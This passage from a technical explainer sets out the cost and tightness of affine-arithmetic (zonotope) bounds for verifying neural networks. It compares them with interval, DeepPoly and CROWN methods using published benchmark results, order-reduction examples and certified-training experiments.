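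Zhang and colleagues also examined GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Earlier research had found that two heads in its first layer, 0.1 and 0.10, detect duplicate words. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, they varied every coordinate of the token vectors by up to 0.0005. They could certify the most-attended token in all 60 sentences for head 0.10, but in only one for head 0.1. At 0.002 they could certify neither head. These regions are small, since by their calibration a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different token.

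The results for deeper layers are less rigorous. Zhang and colleagues replace the preceding layers with a linear approximation, estimate its error from samples, and multiply the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. This does not give a sound bound, although they searched 450 combinations of input and region size and found no counterexamples. They also describe a proved error bound, but on a small four-layer transformer it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate.

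## What does the computation cost, and why does it depend on the input?

Affine arithmetic stores one coefficient per noise symbol for every neuron, and the number of symbols depends on how many ReLUs are unstable. Two images of the same size can therefore take different amounts of time to process in the same network.

### Counting multiplications

An ordinary pass through a dense layer with m inputs and n neurons takes nm multiplications, one per weight. With p noise symbols, affine arithmetic multiplies the weight matrix by p + 1 columns, one for the centre and one for each symbol, so it takes nm(p + 1) multiplications, compared with about 2nm for intervals. If all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit can vary, the calculation takes as many multiplications as 785 ordinary passes, even if no ReLU adds a symbol.

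The ReLUs themselves take little computation. Finding the ranges of n neurons takes about np additions, and rescaling their coefficients takes about np multiplications. Most of the computation they add comes in later layers, which all have to process an extra symbol for each unstable ReLU.

Consider a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 500 neurons and ten outputs, which has about 1.65 million weights. Intervals take 3.3 million multiplications. For affine arithmetic, the number (in millions) depends on how many symbols the input region starts with and how many ReLUs are unstable:

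| Unstable ReLUs per layer | All 784 pixels vary separately | One symbol shifts the overall brightness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,293 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1,671 | 381 |
| 500 | 3,183 | 1,893 |

When every pixel varies, the worst case takes only 2.5 times as much computation as the best. With a single starting symbol, it takes 575 times as much, although a change in brightness is unlikely to make every ReLU unstable.

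These counts include multiplications by zero. A program can skip some of them, because a fresh symbol appears in only one neuron until the next linear layer spreads it to others. Multiplying the weight matrix by the coefficients of all the fresh symbols from one layer then takes at most nm multiplications. From the following layer on, each of these symbols requires as many multiplications as any other.

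The number of symbols can't exceed the number of inputs plus the number of neurons. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to show that the running time grows at most in proportion to the number of symbols, the number of layers and the square of the largest layer width.

### Memory

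Memory can be a tighter limit than time. Suppose a 32 × 32 image with three colour channels starts with 3,072 symbols, and 10,000 unstable ReLUs in the early layers each add one. A layer with 16,384 neurons then needs 16,384 × 13,072 coefficients, or about 214 million. In single precision (four bytes each), they take 0.86 GB, compared with 0.13 MB for the same layer's intervals.

A GPU with 24 GB of memory can hold about 28 such matrices, but the next layer's output takes up some of that memory. This limits how many images the GPU can process at once.

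Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid building such a matrix in a special case. They study small, interpretable networks that imitate one part of a language model. For GPT-2, such a network has 768 inputs, 24,576 hidden neurons and 768 outputs. Adding one new symbol per hidden neuron would give a matrix with 24,576 rows and 25,344 columns, which takes 2.5 GB in single precision.

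The input region is a box, so interval arithmetic gives the exact ranges of the hidden neurons before activation. These ranges determine the slope and error of each enclosure. The program can combine the two weight matrices and the slopes into a single 768 × 768 matrix, and pass the errors through the second layer separately. This needs 1/32 of the time and memory. This shortcut works because there is only one nonlinear layer and only the output ranges matter. With several nonlinear layers, the program has to carry the full affine forms.

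### Why the input region matters

In the running example, let both inputs range from −r to r:

z₁ = 1 + rε₁ + rε₂
z₂ = 1 + rε₁ − rε₂.

Both values range over [1 − 2r, 1 + 2r]. Up to r = 0.5, both ReLUs are on for the whole region, and the affine forms keep their two symbols. For any larger r, both ReLUs are unstable and the forms have four symbols.

The region's position also matters. If its centre moves from (0, 0) to (−1, 0), z₁ and z₂ are both 0 at the centre, so both ReLUs are unstable however small r is. The points where a ReLU's input is 0 form its switching boundary. The analysis adds one symbol for each switching boundary that crosses the region, plus one for each ReLU that the computed bounds wrongly classify as unstable.

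False alarms are ReLUs that look unstable only because the bounds are loose. Intersecting affine and interval ranges prevents some of them, which tightens the bounds and reduces the computation in later layers.

Krukowski and colleagues consider this variation in the amount of computation the main numerical drawback of affine arithmetic. It hardly affects networks with sigmoid or tanh activations. These functions are curved, so every neuron whose input varies at all gets a new symbol, and Singh and colleagues found that the running time did not rise significantly with the radius.

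A program for ReLU networks could also reserve a column for every ReLU and fill it with zeros if the ReLU is stable. The running time would then be predictable, and a GPU could process many images with matrices of equal size, but every image would require as much computation as the worst case.

### DeepZ's running times

The measurements that Singh and colleagues published for DeepZ in 2018 show the effect of the radius. They used the first 100 test images of each dataset and a processor with 14 cores, and had trained all the networks in a way that makes certification easier:

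| Images | Hidden units | Radius | Certified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| Digits | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| Digits | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| Digits | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| Digits | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| Colour photos | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

On the network with 34,688 units, tripling the radius more than tripled the time, while the share of certified images fell by more than half. A larger radius makes more ReLUs unstable. Each unstable ReLU adds computation time and loosens the bounds, so affine arithmetic is slowest on the regions it is least likely to certify.

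Running time depends on more than the number of hidden units. The network with 88,500 units took almost five times as long as a differently structured one with 71,650. The colour photos also start with 3,072 symbols instead of 784, which is probably part of why they took so long even at such a small radius.

### Growth with depth

Suppose a network has L dense layers with n neurons each, all n inputs vary, and a fraction a of the ReLUs in each layer is unstable. The k-th layer then receives n + (k − 1)an symbols. Ignoring the centres, the whole calculation takes

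n³(L + aL(L − 1)/2)

multiplications. If no ReLU is unstable, the work is proportional to the depth. Otherwise it eventually grows with the square of the depth. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, give the same growth rate for zonotopes, L²n³, compared with Ln² for intervals.

Backward bound propagation has no noise symbols, but it repeats work. To bound the neurons in layer k, it starts with that layer's weight matrix, substitutes linear bounds for the ReLUs before it, multiplies by the previous weight matrix, and repeats these last two steps back to the input. This takes k − 1 products of n × n matrices. The program has to do this for every hidden layer because it needs each ReLU's input range to choose its linear bounds. The total is n³L(L − 1)/2 multiplications, or up to twice as many if the lower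 and upper bounds have different coefficients.

For ten layers, backward propagation takes between 45n³ and 90n³ multiplications. Affine arithmetic takes 10n³ if all ReLUs are stable, 19n³ if a fifth are unstable, and 55n³ if all are unstable. In the worst case, the number of multiplications grows with the square of the depth for both methods, but affine arithmetic needs fewer when few ReLUs are unstable. On a digit classifier with 610 hidden neurons, DeepZ was up to 2.5 times as fast as Fast-Lin, an early backward method, and certified the same share of images.

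Backward methods can also save work on stable ReLUs. GPUPoly, which Serre, Müller and colleagues describe in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, first runs a quick interval analysis and tries to skip the slow substitution wherever the intervals are good enough. It is as precise as DeepPoly, an earlier backward verifier, and significantly faster on most networks, but it was no faster on networks trained with adversarial images.

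Doubletons avoid the growth in symbols, but each layer takes on the order of n³ operations, where n is the width of the largest hidden layer. At a width of 5,000, that is 125 billion. Using convolutional layers doesn't reduce this much, because a doubleton's matrices are full even if the weight matrix is mostly zeros. Krukowski and colleagues found the running time unacceptable even for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photos. They recommend affine forms, which gave nearly identical bounds.

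### Current running times

Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, measured several methods on small networks that approximate a function of one variable. CORA is a MATLAB toolbox for calculating with zonotopes and other sets, and auto_LiRPA is a Python library for bounding networks:

| Method | Software | 4 layers | 8 layers | Increase |
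|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | auto_LiRPA | 1.21 ms | 2.35 ms | 1.9-fold |
| CROWN | auto_LiRPA | 13.7 ms | 53.8 ms | 3.9-fold |
| Zonotopes | CORA | 0.17 ms | 0.69 ms | 4.1-fold |

The table doesn't show that zonotopes are faster than intervals, because times from different software aren't comparable. It is more informative about how each method's time grows. Doubling the depth roughly doubled the time for intervals and quadrupled it for the other two methods, as the formulas predict. The close match may be partly luck, because the networks are so small that fixed overheads must affect the times.

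For small networks, affine arithmetic is fast enough to run at every step of training. Kranzlmüller and colleagues train networks whose outputs prove that a control system is safe. For a system with eight state variables, the whole training run took about 640 rounds and 1.0 second on average.

CORA can also run on a GPU and split a difficult region into smaller ones. In the experiments in *Out of the Shadows* (2025), it took 0.7 seconds on average to decide a question about ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The slowest question took 32.5 seconds. The average question required about 1,600 subregions, at less than half a millisecond each, but one required more than 133,000. Questions about a convolutional network from another benchmark took 8.6 seconds on average, although they needed an average of only 3.5 subregions. To save memory, CORA stores only the bounds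 of subregions waiting to be processed, not their coefficients.

Language models are still too large to process as a whole, so Ladner and Althoff used CORA on one transformer block at a time. The median time for one block and one text sample was about 1.4 minutes on a laptop GPU.

GPUs are now standard for this work. In the field's annual competition in 2026, teams chose a machine with a GPU for ten of the 13 tools, including the top eight (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). CORA came sixth. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses backward bound propagation and splits regions. The ranking doesn't measure speed directly, because a tool gets the same points for any correct answer within the time limit.

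### Order reduction

A program can limit the number of symbols by replacing many of them with fewer, but the resulting set is larger. This is especially useful when a network runs repeatedly, as in a control loop, because the symbols would otherwise keep accumulating. The order of a zonotope is its number of symbols divided by its number of dimensions, which here is the number of neurons in the layer.

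The most common method is due to Antoine Girard. To reduce a layer with n neurons to at most ρn symbols, the program

1. ranks the generators, for example by length,
2. keeps the first (ρ − 1)n of them,
3. adds up the absolute values of the remaining coefficients, separately for each neuron,
4. gives each neuron one fresh symbol with this sum as its coefficient.

*Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) attributes ranking by length to Girard, but Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, attribute it to Christophe Combastel. The transformer verifier DeepT similarly keeps a fixed number of symbols with the largest total coefficients and encloses the rest in a box.

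The reduction is sound because the discarded terms of a neuron can never add up to more than the new coefficient. For example, take two neurons with five symbols:

x = 4ε₁ + 3ε₂ + ε₃ + 2ε₄ + ε₅
y = 3ε₁ − 4ε₂ + 2ε₃ − ε₄ + ε₅.

To get down to four symbols, Girard's method keeps ε₁ and ε₂, whose generators have length 5, and boxes the other three. The discarded coefficients add up to 4 for each neuron:

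x = 4ε₁ + 3ε₂ + 4ε₆
y = 3ε₁ − 4ε₂ + 4ε₇.

This saves only one symbol, but two fresh symbols could also replace a thousand short ones. The ranges of x and y are still [−11, 11], but the reduction gives looser bounds in the next linear layer. Before the reduction, the bounds were ±14 for x + y and ±12 for x − y. Now they are ±16 for both.

### How wrapping returns

The extra width comes from the wrapping effect, because the program has put an upright box around the part of the set that ε₃, ε₄ and ε₅ describe. For each generator g and the next weight matrix M, Krsmanović and colleagues define the wrapping cost as the sum of the entries of |M||g| minus the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Mg. If the next layer computes x + y and x − y, the generator (1, 2) of ε₃ adds 3 + 3 to the two half-widths with boxing and 3 + 1 without, so its wrapping cost is 2. The other two discarded symbols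 each have a wrapping cost of 2. The total of 6 equals the combined increase in the half-widths, 2 for the sum and 4 for the difference.

With a limit of two symbols, Girard's method would box everything, which is the same as interval arithmetic if done after every layer. The rotated square would again double in radius every two rotations. Keeping the long generators limits this growth to the small boxed remainder. If the remainder starts at 1 percent of the radius and the program boxes it again after each 45-degree rotation, it reaches 16 percent after eight rotations.

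Other methods tilt the box. Joseph Scott's method discards the short generators and lengthens the ones it keeps. In the example, the discarded generator (1, 2) equals 0.4 times (4, 3) minus 0.2 times (3, −4). The absolute values of these factors, summed over all three discarded generators, are 0.88 and 0.64, so the method multiplies the generators of ε₁ and ε₂ by 1.88 and 1.64. Another option is a box along the principal axes, the directions in which the generators spread most and least, which here are the two diagonals.

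| Method | Symbols | x | x + y | x − y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 5 | ±11 | ±14 | ±12 |
| Girard | 4 | ±11 | ±16 | ±16 |
| Scott | 2 | ±12.4 | ±14.8 | ±13.4 |
| Box along the principal axes | 2 | ±13 | ±14 | ±12 |
| Upright box | 2 | ±11 | ±22 | ±22 |

The box along the principal axes doesn't loosen the bounds on x + y and x − y because the next layer happens to compute values along these axes. If the layer used only x, an upright box would be better.

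RAZeR, the method of Krsmanović and colleagues, uses the next matrix to decide for each generator whether to box it or to absorb it as Scott's method does. On eleven control problems, it gave tighter sets than the fixed methods in almost all cases and took about 10 percent longer to run. A network's next weight matrix is always known, so the idea should suit networks too, but Krsmanović and colleagues did not test it on any.

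Order reduction can also spoil the cancellation in skip connections. If a program reduces the output of a block but not the block's input, the two no longer share the discarded symbols. The bounds on their sum are still sound but wider than necessary. Reducing both together, as one longer vector, keeps some of the dependence between them.

### CH-Zonotopes

Some networks apply the same layer over and over until the values settle. There is no fixed limit on the number of repetitions, so ordinary affine forms could grow indefinitely. Müller and colleagues designed the CH-Zonotope for such networks. It describes n neurons by

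a + Aν + diag(b)η,

where a is the centre, ν contains the shared noise symbols, and η contains one private symbol per neuron. The private part is a box, so it takes only one number per neuron, stored in the vector b.

- At a ReLU, the program multiplies the old private coefficient by λ and adds μ, the coefficient of the new error. This loses nothing, because both errors affect only this neuron. The matrix A gets no new columns, however many ReLUs are unstable.
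- At a linear layer, each private error spreads to many neurons. The program therefore moves the private errors into A as n extra columns and sets b to zero.
- At regular intervals, the program replaces all columns of A with n new ones along the principal axes, as in the table above. With k old columns, this takes on the order of n²(n + k) operations.

The size of the representation stays limited, so the total cost grows with Ln³ instead of L²n³ and no longer depends on the number of unstable ReLUs. Müller and colleagues report that their verifier was about 100 times as fast as earlier ones for this type of network and certified more inputs.

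In wide layers, however, order reduction may not reduce the number of symbols. The layer in the memory example has 13,072 symbols for 16,384 neurons, so its order is only 0.8. Boxing everything would create 16,384 private errors, which the next dense layer would turn into more columns than before. Reduction is more useful after a narrow layer. If the next layer has 100 neurons, the program can keep the 900 longest generators, box the rest, and continue with 1,000 symbols instead of 13,072.

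## How tight are the bounds in practice?

Researchers measure tightness by comparing the computed output range with the range that sampled inputs produce, or by counting the images that a method certifies. The comparison requires a good estimate of the true range, which is hard to get for a network with many inputs. The count depends on the radius of the input region, because any reasonable method certifies nearly every image at a tiny radius and none at a large one.

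### Output widths near the decision boundary

Krukowski and colleagues compared output widths for intervals, doubletons and affine forms. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Digits (1,797 digit images of 8 × 8 pixels). They trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons for Digits, and convolutional networks in up to three sizes for the other sets.

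Most of their tests use points where the network is nearly undecided. They picked one image from each class, drew a straight line from one of these images to each of the others, and took a point on each line, which is a blend of the two images, close to where the predicted class changes. They then placed a box of radius ε around each point, bounded the class probabilities over the box, and recorded the width of the widest range.

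Affine forms and doubletons gave bounds of nearly identical width, far tighter than those from intervals. On networks with ordinary training, the interval bounds reached a width of 1 at moderate radii, so they gave no information about the output probability. The affine bounds remained useful at larger radii, and on the medium and large MNIST networks they stayed close to the sampled range. The methods ranked the same way on ten images with half the pixels set to zero.

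Interval training, which adds interval bounds to the training loss, narrowed the gap between interval and affine widths. The gap shrank further as the training radius grew, but a larger radius also made it harder to reach satisfactory accuracy.

These experiments measure how much uncertainty the bounds add, not how many images they certify. Near a decision boundary the class changes, so no sound method could certify more than a tiny region. Krukowski and colleagues also left out backward methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly, the main competitors of affine arithmetic. Their results establish that affine forms beat intervals, a weak baseline, on these networks.

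### What random samples miss

Krukowski and colleagues ran 1,000 random inputs from each region through the network and drew the smallest box around the outputs. The true range is at least as wide as this box and at most as wide as the affine range, so if the box and the affine range are close in width, the affine bounds must be nearly exact. If they are far apart, the affine bounds could be loose, or the samples could have missed the extreme outputs.

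In high dimensions, random sampling is likely to miss the extremes. Consider the sum of n inputs that each vary uniformly between −1 and 1. Its maximum is n, but its standard deviation is only √(n/3), and the largest of 1,000 random sums is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean:

| Inputs | True maximum | Typical largest of 1,000 samples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (Digits) | 64 | 15 | 23% |
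| 784 (MNIST) | 784 | 52 | 7% |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 104 | 3% |

Much of any gap between the affine and sampled widths may be due to the sampling, although a network is not a plain sum, and an output that depends mainly on a few pixels is easier to sample. A gradient-guided search for the smallest and largest outputs would give a better reference.

### Same slopes, same bounds

Counting certified images avoids this problem. By this measure, Singh and colleagues found DeepZ exactly as precise as the backward method Fast-Lin.

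DeepZ and Fast-Lin agree because they enclose each unstable ReLU in the same strip, between the lines λx and λx + 2μ. Suppose a program wants an upper bound on a sum of terms vᵢyᵢ, where each yᵢ is the output of a ReLU with input xᵢ. Backward substitution replaces yᵢ by the upper line if vᵢ is positive and by the lower line if vᵢ is negative. Both lines have slope λᵢ, so in either case the term becomes

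vᵢλᵢxᵢ + vᵢμᵢ + |vᵢ|μᵢ.

The last two parts add up to 2vᵢμᵢ for a positive vᵢ and to 0 for a negative one, as required. Affine arithmetic gives the same expression, because it multiplies the form λᵢxᵢ + μᵢ + μᵢε′ by vᵢ, and the new symbol ε′ then adds |vᵢ|μᵢ to the upper bound.

The coefficient of xᵢ is vᵢλᵢ whatever the sign of vᵢ, so both methods compute the same product of weight matrices and slopes, one multiplying forwards from the input and the other backwards from the output. Both therefore give the same bounds l and u for the second layer of ReLUs, use the same strips there, and give the same bounds in every later layer.

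In the running example, the backward upper bound on y₁ − y₂ uses y₁ ≤ 0.75z₁ + 0.75 and y₂ ≥ 0.75z₂. Combining these gives y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.75(z₁ − z₂) + 0.75 = 1.5ε₂ + 0.75, which is at most 2.25. The affine forms give the same bound.

### Two slopes instead of one

Backward substitution doesn't need parallel lines, because it uses only one of the two lines for each neuron at each step. DeepPoly, introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), therefore uses lines with different slopes. It keeps the upper line with slope λ, but its lower line is y = 0 if u ≤ −l and y = x otherwise. Together with a vertical line at one end of the input interval, these lines form a triangle that is never larger in area than the minimal-area strip and can be half as large. CROWN also lets the lower slope differ from the upper one.

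A single affine form cannot describe such a triangle. Its new symbol only shifts a line up or down, so the upper and lower edges of the region it describes are always parallel.

The network that Singh and colleagues use to illustrate DeepPoly starts like the running example without the constant 1. Its first two ReLUs have the inputs ε₁ + ε₂ and ε₁ − ε₂, and affine arithmetic bounds the sum of their outputs by [−1, 3]. DeepPoly uses the lower line y = 0 for both and gets [0, 3]. This sum then enters another ReLU, which DeepPoly recognises as always on, while plain affine arithmetic has to enclose it. The final margin is the output of this ReLU plus 1. DeepPoly finds its exact minimum, 1, and affine arithmetic finds 0.25. Both certify the class, but if the constant were 0.5 instead of 1, only DeepPoly would. (Intersecting the affine bounds with interval bounds would also give the exact minimum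 here.)

Different slopes can also make a bound worse. In the running example with the constant, l = −1 and u = 3, so DeepPoly uses the lower line y = x. The upper bound on y₁ − y₂ becomes

0.75z₁ + 0.75 − z₂ = 0.5 − 0.25ε₁ + 1.75ε₂,

which is at most 2.5, compared with 2.25 for affine arithmetic. The ε₁ terms no longer cancel, because one has the coefficient 0.75 and the other 1. This happens even though DeepPoly's triangle has area 2 and the strip has area 3.

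α-CROWN avoids having to choose in advance. It treats the lower slopes as adjustable and improves them by gradient ascent until the final bound stops getting better. For a lower slope s in this example, the bound is 2.25 + |0.75 − s|, so the search would end at 0.75, the slope that affine arithmetic uses.

### How much the second slope helps

Singh and colleagues compared DeepZ and DeepPoly on the first 100 test images of each dataset, leaving out those that the network misclassified:

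| Images | Network | Radius | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,810 units, ordinary training | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| Digits | 4,106 units, ordinary training | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| Digits | 3,010 sigmoid units | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| Digits | 3,010 tanh units | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| Colour photos | 7,178 units | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |
| Digits | 34,688 units, trained for certification | 0.1 | 97% | 97% |
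| Digits | 34,688 units, trained for certification | 0.2 | 79% | 78% |
| Digits | 34,688 units, trained for certification | 0.3 | 37% | 43% |
| Colour photos | 62,464 units, trained for certification | 0.008 | 33% | 40% |

The second slope makes a large difference on the fully connected networks (the first five rows), but on the convolutional networks trained for certification it matters only at the larger radii. DeepZ certified slightly more images than DeepPoly in one row of the table and on two smaller convolutional networks at small radii, although the paper describes DeepPoly as always more precise than its competitors.

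Which method is faster depends on the type of network. DeepPoly was up to four times as fast as DeepZ on the fully connected digit networks. On the convolutional network with 34,688 units, however, DeepPoly took 50 seconds per image at radius 0.1, while DeepZ took 5. Convolutions produce affine forms with many zero coefficients, which DeepZ exploits better than DeepPoly does.

### The verification contest

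More recent comparisons come from VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verification programs that began in 2020. Each program has to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven programs. On each of the 16 main benchmarks, the best program received 100 points and the others received proportionally fewer.

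| Place | Program | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,567 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | 1,430 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,228 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| 4 | CORA | 987 | 926 | 946 |

PyRAT and CORA both rely on zonotopes. PyRAT proved only 72 percent as many properties as the winner, α,β-CROWN, and CORA 62 percent. They came closer at finding counterexamples, for which tight bounds are less important. PyRAT found 94 percent as many as α,β-CROWN, and CORA 87 percent.

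Looser bounds are probably not the only reason. PyRAT ran without a GPU and entered 15 of the 16 benchmarks, while CORA entered 14. All four programs also split difficult problems into smaller ones, so the contest measures more than the tightness of each program's bounds. Still, Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best programs are converging on one design, which combines linear bound propagation on a GPU with splitting.

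### Transformers

Affine arithmetic compares similarly with other methods for verifying transformers. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepT, the zonotope verifier, is notably more efficient than an earlier backward-propagation verifier by Shi and colleagues, but does not achieve better verification results.

The products in attention illustrate how the two approaches differ. Suppose x and y have centres a and b and half-widths r and s. The product rule for affine forms amounts to enclosing xy between two parallel planes,

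bx + ay − ab − rs and bx + ay − ab + rs.

Shi and colleagues use planes with different slopes. If x is at least l and y is at least k, their lower bound is kx + ly − lk, which is below xy by (x − l)(y − k). Averaged over all pairs (x, y), this bound and the one from affine arithmetic are both too low by rs. However, the plane of Shi and colleagues is exact along two edges of the rectangle of possible pairs, while the plane from affine arithmetic is exact only at two corners.

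Huang and colleagues point out that whether a proof succeeds depends on the error at the input where the margin is smallest, not on the average error. They therefore connect the known planes by a continuous family and have the program search it for the plane that gives the best final bound, as α-CROWN does for ReLU. The affine plane is the midpoint of this family. With this method and a second one based on curved bounds, they verified 85 percent of the cases that existing methods could not.

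### Looseness and depth

Fingerhut and colleagues measured tightness on networks with a single input, where sampling is reliable. The networks approximate the function sin x + 0.3 sin 3x + 0.05x. Each is mixed-monotone, here meaning that it is the difference of two subnetworks without negative weights. The table gives the width of the computed range divided by that of the sampled range, for a radius of 0.05:

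| Layers | Intervals | Affine forms | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.004 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

Bounds from affine forms and CROWN start out almost equally tight, but the affine bounds loosen more with each layer. α-CROWN is nearly exact at every depth, but at eight layers it takes 80 times as long as CROWN.

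IBP gives unusually tight bounds here because the network is the difference of two subnetworks without negative weights. Each subnetwork's output never falls when its input rises, so its extreme values occur at the ends of the input interval, and IBP finds them exactly. IBP loses precision only when it subtracts one subnetwork from the other. Affine arithmetic still encloses every nonlinear function in a strip, which loosens its bounds at each layer.

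On unconstrained networks for the same function, the affine range was 1.08 times as wide as the sampled range at two layers and 1.38 times as wide at eight. The bounds are looser for larger input regions. When the region's radius grew 100-fold, the affine range at eight layers grew about 1,200-fold.

The results for many inputs are less clear. For unconstrained networks, the affine range was 1.77 times as wide as the sampled range with 20 inputs and 360 times as wide with 100. But the networks with 100 inputs had learned their task poorly. The appendix excludes such networks from comparisons between methods, although the main text includes these. When only two of the 100 inputs varied, the affine range was 2.6 times as wide as the sampled one.

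### Repeated use

Errors matter more when a network runs repeatedly on its own output. Fingerhut and colleagues trained six ordinary networks, three with three layers and three with eight, to predict the water levels in two connected tanks four seconds ahead. They ran each network from 20 different boxes of possible starting levels, using the output zonotope of each step as the input for the next. After every step they applied Girard's order reduction, which left at most 40 noise symbols for the two levels.

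With three layers, the enclosure was 1.3 times as large as the sampled set at first and 4.3 times as large after 33 steps. It was never more than 6.9 times as large.

With eight layers, the median size of the enclosure passed a million after 11 steps and reached about 3 × 10³⁷ after 30. The true set shrank throughout, by a factor of more than 10,000 in total. In 26 of the 60 runs, the numbers eventually became too large for the calculation to continue.

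The size exceeded 1,000 in 41 runs and stayed below 10 in the other 19, a split that the median obscures. A threshold in the size of the input set would explain this, because the enclosure grows more than in proportion to the input set. If the set is small, the network shrinks it more than the approximation errors enlarge it, and the errors become smaller at the next step. If the set is large, the errors enlarge it more than the network shrinks it, and the next step starts from an even larger set.

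Order reduction brings back some of the wrapping effect, so Fingerhut and colleagues tested how much it loosened the bounds by repeating the experiment with limits between 20 and 400 noise symbols, for both the tanks and a pendulum. Raising the limit from 40 to 400 made the enclosure about ten times smaller after 20 steps, but did not change the median step at which the enclosure first became more than 100 times as large as the sampled set. Going from 200 to 400 symbols barely changed the enclosure's size. The main cause of the looseness must therefore be the error from enclosing the nonlinear functions, which keeping more symbols for old errors cannot reduce.

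### Why training with loose bounds works

Certified training minimises a loss that includes a bound on the network's worst-case output. Training with interval bounds has given the best results in practice, as Krukowski and colleagues note, even though intervals are the loosest bounds in common use.

One reason is that training with interval bounds can change the network until those bounds are tight. Suppose two hidden neurons both carry the same value x, which lies in [−1, 1], and the output is 3x − 2x. The true half-width is 1, but interval arithmetic gives 5. Interval training can reduce this to 1 by changing the weights from 3 and −2 to 1 and 0, which leaves the output equal to x. Affine arithmetic gives 1 for both sets of weights, so training with affine bounds does not favor this change.

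The mixed-monotone networks provide a direct test, since their training penalises the width of a range that is identical to the one from IBP. Fingerhut and colleagues measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions:

| Weight of the penalty | Sine function: width ratio | R² | Tanks: width ratio | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 0.985 | 1.88 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.986 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
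| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.988 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.939 | 1.00 | 0.865 |

A small penalty removed almost all of the looseness without reducing accuracy. Predictions got worse under a larger penalty because there was no looseness left to remove, so it could only flatten the function.

Training cannot always make the intervals exact. The function 1 − |x − 1| rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2. Its range has width 1, but Fingerhut and colleagues prove that any mixed-monotone network of their type gives a bound at least as wide as the total rise and fall, which is 2.

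Tighter bounds can also be harder to optimise. DeepPoly's lower line switches abruptly when u passes −l. In the running example, suppose the constant in z₁ and z₂ is c instead of 1. DeepPoly then bounds y₁ − y₂ by about 2 when c is just below zero and by about 3 when c is just above zero. Gradient descent follows the local gradient, which does not reflect such a jump. The minimal-area enclosure has no jumps, because λ and μ change continuously with l and u. But its slopes depend on all the earlier weights, so a single training step can change many slopes at once.

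Interval training produces networks that are easy to verify, so its success is not evidence that intervals are good at verifying a given network. A tighter method can certify these networks at larger radii than intervals can.

### Training with zonotopes

Set-based training uses zonotopes in place of intervals. Kranzlmüller and colleagues apply it to barrier certificates, functions that prove a physical system never enters an unsafe state. Such a function must be positive on all unsafe states and zero or negative on all starting states. Wherever it is zero, it must decrease as the system moves. The program bounds the relevant quantities with zonotopes and adds up the amounts by which the bounds violate these three conditions. If the total reaches zero, the trained network is a valid certificate and needs no separate verification.

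Set-based training produced a valid certificate in all ten runs on each of 13 test systems with up to nine state variables. FOSSIL, a competing program that alternates between training and verification, solved every system in at least some runs, but its success rate on three of them was 70 to 90 percent. On the system with eight variables, FOSSIL took about 48 times as long on average as set-based training. On another system, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds, while set-based training took 19 seconds.

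The perfect success rate depends on choosing suitable settings for each system. Kranzlmüller and colleagues varied the network size and the way they split the state space. On the hardest of three systems, most combinations never succeeded, and the best succeeded in nine of ten runs. The networks had only five to ten neurons per layer, so the results do not show whether zonotopes would also be better than intervals for training large image classifiers.

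## Can the ReLU loss be reduced, and at what price?

Several methods recover part of what the minimal-area enclosure loses. The cheapest repeat the calculation with better slopes, and the most expensive distinguish every combination of on and off ReLUs. The running example without the constant 1 is a convenient test for them. Its two ReLUs have the inputs

z₁ = ε₁ + ε₂
z₂ = ε₁ − ε₂,

which both range over [−2, 2]. The sum of their outputs, y₁ + y₂, lies in [0, 2], but affine arithmetic gives [−1, 3].

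### Tuning the slopes

The minimal-area slope depends only on l and u. A program can instead choose a slope s between 0 and 1 for each unstable ReLU to suit the bound it is computing. Any such slope is sound if the new symbol covers the larger of the two gaps, −sl and (1 − s)u.

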